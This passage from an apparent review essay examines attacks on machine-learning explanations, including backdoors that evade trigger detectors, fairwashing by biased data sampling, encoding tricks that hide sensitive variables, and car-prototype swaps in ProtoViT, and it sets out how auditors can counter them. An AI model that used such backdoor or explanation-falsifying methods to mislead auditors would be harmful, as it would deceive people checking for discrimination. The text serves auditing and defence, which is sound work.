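Noppel cites only one defence against backdoors, by Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024). After receiving a model, the user replaces the layers that normalise its internal values with layers of a different type. This changes the model's architecture, and Noppel considers it an open question whether the defence works against an attacker who expects it. He also found that adding noise to the images did not help, because the network's ordinary accuracy began to fall at 0.25 standard deviations of noise, while the backdoor kept working until 2.5. Two tools, SentiNet and Februus,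 look for triggers by checking which part of an image GradCAM highlights, and his backdoors evaded both by making GradCAM highlight something else.

Existing defences still cover data poisoning poorly. Noppel knows of no method for cleaning training data that was designed to stop attacks on explanations. Some general cleaning methods use explanations to find suspicious examples, so an attacker who can falsify explanations might evade them too. The total variation bound limits how far tampering with the reference data can move a PD curve, but it can't be used to detect the tampering.

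Rule of Thumb can explain the output of language models available only through a company's interface. On a set of Indian court judgments, its highlights scored 0.77 for agreement with the passages that human annotators had marked, compared with 0.74 for SHAP and 0.47 for random highlighting. This test measured agreement with annotators rather than resistance to attack, so it does little to close the gap for language models. For concept-based explanations, which describe a prediction in terms of human ideas such as "striped", the survey lists one attack paper and no defence. Baniecki and Biecek also called for more work on graphs and time series, and a later survey by Pachl, Langer and Markert still lists both as little studied.

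In experiments first published in 2023, Noppel and his colleagues also tested attackers who adapt to a defence. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many slightly noisy copies of an image, weakened their backdoor a little. Once they included SmoothGrad in the attack's design, the backdoor was fully effective again. A defence tested only against attacks designed before it existed may therefore look much stronger than it is.

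Attacks have meanwhile spread to new settings. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, changed the explanations of ImageNet photographs in one step, using only the model's predictions and explanations. Earlier attacks without access to the weights used slower genetic searches. A company therefore can't protect its explanations just by keeping the model's weights secret. Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, altered 100 recordings so that detectors of AI-generated music gave the same verdicts but different explanations. The changes were designed to be inaudible. They conclude that detectors based on attention, the mechanism behind transformers, are easier to steer than convolutional ones. Their ranking gives this mixed support, since the two attention-based detectors were the most and least fragile of the three.

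### Repairing the method or the model

Baniecki and Biecek leave open whether defenders should repair the explanation method or the model. One reason to repair the model is that the instability often comes from it. Smoothing a network can protect several gradient-based explanations at once, and Boopathy and colleagues (2020) found that their version also made the network's predictions harder to attack. A network with rounded activation functions also needs only one calculation per explanation, while SmoothGrad needed 50 in Noppel's tests.

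An auditor can repair the explanation method without the developer's help. Realistic sampling works on a finished model of any type, including one that a dishonest developer built to deceive. Retraining produces a different model, and explaining the new model does little to explain decisions the old one has already made. An auditor will therefore usually have to repair the method, while an honest developer can also retrain the model. Neither repair helps if someone has altered the reference data, because even a sound method applied to a sound model will then describe the wrong population. In that case, the auditor needs data from a source the developer doesn't control.

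## Using explanations as evidence in an audit

An auditor who uses an explanation as evidence has to decide where to get the reference data, how much access to the model to demand, which explanations to compare, and what to conclude from them. Each choice protects against only some kinds of tampering.

### Who supplies the reference data

The heart-disease case implies that auditors should take the reference data from records that the developer can't edit.

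If an auditor has no independent data, checking the supplied data for signs of tampering is not enough. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) showed that a company could cut a sensitive variable's SHAP attribution by up to 90% by choosing which rows to hand over, without the auditor's tests detecting the manipulation.

In their scenario, the auditor already knows that the model favours one group, and uses SHAP to find out why. The attributions of all the variables add up to the gap between the groups:

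sum of attributions = average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B.

Suppose a model gives women an average score of 0.4 and men 0.6, so the gap is −0.2. Without manipulation, an explanation might attribute −0.12 to sex and −0.08 to income. If an attack cut the amount attributed to sex by 90%, the explanation would attribute only −0.012 to sex and −0.188 to income. The total would still be −0.2, so the auditor would see the expected gap but attribute nearly all of it to income.

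The auditor's tests compared only the model's predictions for the supplied rows with its predictions for the whole dataset, because the company had kept the other columns private. The tests consistently detected Baniecki and Biecek's earlier attack on SHAP, which altered values and could create unrealistic rows, but a biased selection of genuine rows is harder to detect.

The auditor can pick row numbers at random and ask for those rows, which stops the company from choosing convenient ones. The company could still have falsified the whole file beforehand, though. Independent data protect against both problems, but not against a doctored model or poisoned training data.

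In *Model Science*, their most recent statement on the subject, Biecek and Samek (2025) recommend studying one fixed model on training data, later data, data from other settings and even synthetic data. Their advice is about analysing models in general, but it suits an audit well. If the curve for age rises on one hospital's records and falls on another's, the auditor learns that no single curve describes the model. Using several sources also reduces the effect of a falsified file from one of them.

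### How much access to the model

The auditor needs at least to send rows to the model and read its predictions. This access is enough to calculate PD, SHAP and LIME independently, so the developer can't simply hand over explanations taken from another model.

Biecek and Samek rank evaluations by how hard they test a model. At level 1, the evaluator reuses the training data. Level 2 uses a random part of the data held back from training. Level 3 uses data from another period or region, as audit teams in financial institutions do for credit scoring. At level 4, the evaluator searches for cases where the model fails, without seeing inside it. Their example is an insurance customer who tries out false mileages to get a lower premium. Level 5 gives the evaluator full access to the model, including its gradients. They write that people rarely examine models at the higher levels.

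These levels describe tests of a model's predictions, but an auditor can test explanations in the same way. A genetic search for a misleading PD curve needs only level 4 access, while the faster gradient search needs level 5. With full access, the auditor can also try to prove that no small change can falsify an explanation. Full access doesn't reliably expose a backdoor, because the auditor doesn't know which trigger to try.

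Even full access to a model helps little if it isn't the one in use. The attack results therefore suggest that the auditor should also collect decisions that real people have received and check whether the model reproduces them. This would expose a crude substitute, but one that closely imitates the real model could still pass, so access to the live system is better. A model that behaves differently on artificial rows would also pass, and the auditor needs the realistic sampling methods designed for SHAP and LIME to deal with it.

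### Which explanations to compare

Biecek and Samek argue in their 2024 position paper that no single explanation can describe a complex model, and that people should combine several explanations that show different aspects of it. They also recommend comparing the model with others that are about equally accurate but work differently. If one of those relies less on a sensitive variable, an auditor can ask the developer why the company didn't choose it.

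Comparing explanation methods helps against an attack aimed at only one of them. It helps much less against falsified reference data, because PD and SHAP may both depend on the same file. Disagreement between methods doesn't prove tampering, since they measure different things.

An auditor should also ask how the developer encoded the variables. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) changed the SHAP score for age without changing the model, by grouping ages into ranges before calculating the explanation. In their invented example, a lender's model rejects Ann, who is 30 and younger than the other applicants. SHAP gives her age a lot of weight because 30 is unusual in the data. If the lender records age only as "below 50" or "50 and above", Ann's age looks typical and its score falls.

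The effect also appeared in US census survey data. When Hwang and colleagues grouped ages into 12 ranges, age dropped from the most important variable to the fifth for one person. They then searched for the ranges that would hide age best. Even with two ranges, at least 88% of the explanations still agreed with the model's original decisions, so a check for agreement would not have exposed most of them. In a second dataset, about public health insurance, putting White and Black people in one category brought the score for race close to zero.

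Analysts routinely group ages and merge small categories, so a misleading SHAP score doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive. Hwang and colleagues also retrained the model on the grouped data, and the scores changed there too. Those changes are less worrying, since a model that can't distinguish a 30-year-old from a 45-year-old does make less use of age, and a lower score may be correct.

Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits cover data preparation as well as the model. An auditor could do this by obtaining the raw columns and calculating the explanation with the encoding the model uses. That would rule out an encoding introduced only for the explanation, but it wouldn't show whether the developer had chosen the model's own encoding to disguise discrimination.

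### What the result allows the auditor to conclude

When an explanation suggests that a model uses sex, an auditor with access to the model can test this directly by taking 1,000 real applicants, changing only the recorded sex, and counting how many decisions change. If 80 change, the model uses sex. Anyone with access can repeat the test. The count also includes changes in opposite directions, which can cancel out in a partial dependence plot.

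Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, go further and argue that explanations of single decisions are often redundant for an outside examiner, who would do better to test the decisions directly. Direct tests are stronger evidence, but when a model has dozens of interacting variables, an auditor can still use an explanation to choose which ones to test first.

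A test that finds no problem is harder to interpret. If no decisions change when the auditor changes the recorded sex, the model doesn't use that column for those applicants. It may still treat men and women differently through other columns. Laberge and colleagues give the example of hiring for a job that involves carrying heavy objects. A model that considers only height and muscle mass will hire more men. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the job requires those attributes, which SHAP can't determine.

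Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, conclude that post-hoc explanations can never certify that a model reasons fairly. They criticise Baniecki and Biecek's survey for presenting fairwashing as one attack among others, when in their view every post-hoc explanation carries this risk. They argue that data on a model's inputs and outputs can't establish what would happen if a person's group changed, unless the auditor also makes causal assumptions. For example, changing the sex column leaves height unchanged, although sex influences height.

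Adversarial attacks on explanations are a good reason not to certify a model as fair based on an explanation. An auditor can still use an explanation to find a fault and then confirm it by direct test. The auditor can report that a model's decisions changed with sex for certain applicants, or that a PD curve was flat on a named dataset. But neither a flat curve nor a low SHAP score shows that the model doesn't discriminate.

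### Models that are meant to explain themselves

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones. If a model's own structure serves as its explanation, there is no separate calculation to falsify.

This proposal is strong for small models of tabular data. If a credit score adds up points for six variables, an auditor can read the points and recalculate any decision by hand. Biecek and Samek object that even linear models and decision trees become hard to analyse with as few as ten parameters, and that real ones often have hundreds. They also warn that calling a model transparent creates the illusion that it is correct and unbiased. A six-variable score could still penalise people for their postcode, although an auditor would see the penalty.

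Interpretability is harder to achieve for images, which usually require deep networks. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) tested ProtoViT, a type of network that Rudin helped design. It classifies a photograph by comparing patches of it with prototypes, which are stored patches from training photographs. The explanation shows the matching pairs, so a user might see that a bird's wing resembles the wing of a known species. However, the network compares lists of numbers it calculates from the patches, and patches with similar numbers may not look similar to a person.

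Baniecki and Biecek trained the networks on photographs of birds. They then replaced the prototypes with patches from photographs of cars, choosing those whose numerical representations were closest to the originals, and fine-tuned the networks. The most accurate network still classified 85.7% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 87.2% before, but the smallest network's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 77.8%. In one network, the main reason given for identifying a bird as a least auklet was that its eye resembled a car headlight.

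Baniecki and Biecek used birds of other species as prototypes in a bird classifier, and the most accurate network still scored 85.6%. An auditor would notice cars in the classifier's explanations, but this substitution would be much harder to spot. The experiment shows that good accuracy and plausible-looking matches don't establish that the matches mean what a user thinks they mean. Baniecki and Biecek also built backdoors into PIP-Net, another prototype network, so that a small trigger changed its diagnosis of a skin image or X-ray, often without appearing in the explanation.

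Baniecki and Biecek suggest concept bottleneck models for applications where security matters. Such a model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "black wing", and then uses only those predictions to choose the label. It has no prototypes to replace, and a person can compare each named concept with the image. Baniecki and Biecek did not test this suggestion. They note that nobody had yet studied backdoors in these models, and that attackers might target versions in which software generates the concepts.

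Given these results, an auditor should test a supposedly interpretable network as thoroughly as any other. Baniecki and Biecek tested only deep image networks, so their results don't refute Rudin's case for small tabular models.

### Questioning a model or justifying it

In their 2024 position paper, Biecek and Samek divide explainable AI (XAI) into two cultures, named after the red teams that attack computer systems to find weaknesses and the blue teams that defend them. RED XAI helps specialists research, explore and debug models. BLUE XAI is for customers, patients and other users, and deals with responsibility, law, trust and ethics. Biecek and Samek want more work on RED XAI. They reply to Rudin that her criticism applies to explanations that make a bad model look acceptable, and that explanations used to look for faults are most needed when the stakes are high.

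The attacks give this position some support. A company that writes an explanation to reassure customers has a reason to make it flattering, and the customers can't check it. Someone who uses explanations to look for faults can vary the data, try other methods and test whatever they find.

Biecek and Samek count auditors among the specialists whom RED XAI serves, yet the person deceived in the PD attack is an auditor. Expertise didn't help, because the developer controlled the data. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones, and this distinction predicts the danger better than expertise does. In a cooperative setting, such as a team debugging its own model, everyone wants an accurate explanation. In an adversarial setting, such as a dispute over a refused loan, the provider of the explanation may gain by misleading. An outside audit can be adversarial even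 though both sides are experts.

There is also a strong case for giving explanations to the people a decision affects. Someone refused a loan can't commission an audit, and an audit of average behaviour may miss a mistake in one person's file. If the bank says that low income led to the refusal, the applicant can point out an error in the income it recorded. If it says that another 10,000 euros of income would have secured the loan, the applicant has a specific claim that they or a court can test.

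Bordt and colleagues doubt that post-hoc methods can serve people like Mr Smith, because the bank can choose among many possible explanations and will prefer one that is hard to contest. This is a reason to check the bank's explanations rather than withhold them. An auditor with access to the model could take a sample of the explanations sent to customers and test whether they match the model's behaviour. In Mr Smith's case, the auditor would raise the recorded income by 10,000 euros and run the model again. This test would catch a false explanation, but not a true one that the bank chose to distract from a worse reason.

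### XAI-washing and European law

Baniecki and Biecek warn in their survey of "XAI-washing", in which a company tries to satisfy a legal requirement by suggesting that its product uses XAI, although the explanations aren't authentic. They leave open how attacks on explanations fit into the European Union's AI Act or the right to explanation. They also propose a public record of harms caused by explanation methods, modelled on the AI Incident Database.

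Bordt and colleagues examined the AI Act while it was still a draft. The draft required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but "users" meant the organisations that deployed a system, such as a bank, not the bank's customers. Bordt and colleagues concluded that the draft created no general duty to explain a model in the computer scientist's sense. It required providers to tell users how robust a system was, but not how robust explanations of it were. Some people read the existing data protection law, the GDPR, as containing a right to explanation, but Bordt and colleagues found it unclear how to put that law into practice.

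The adopted Act differs from that draft and has a separate article, Article 86, on explanations of individual decisions. The EU's Court of Justice has also dealt with the GDPR's rules on information about automated decisions, in case C-203/22. An analysis of the draft can't establish what the law now requires, or whether it obliges a company to protect its explanations against manipulation. An auditor therefore needs advice on current law before accepting an explanation as proof of compliance.
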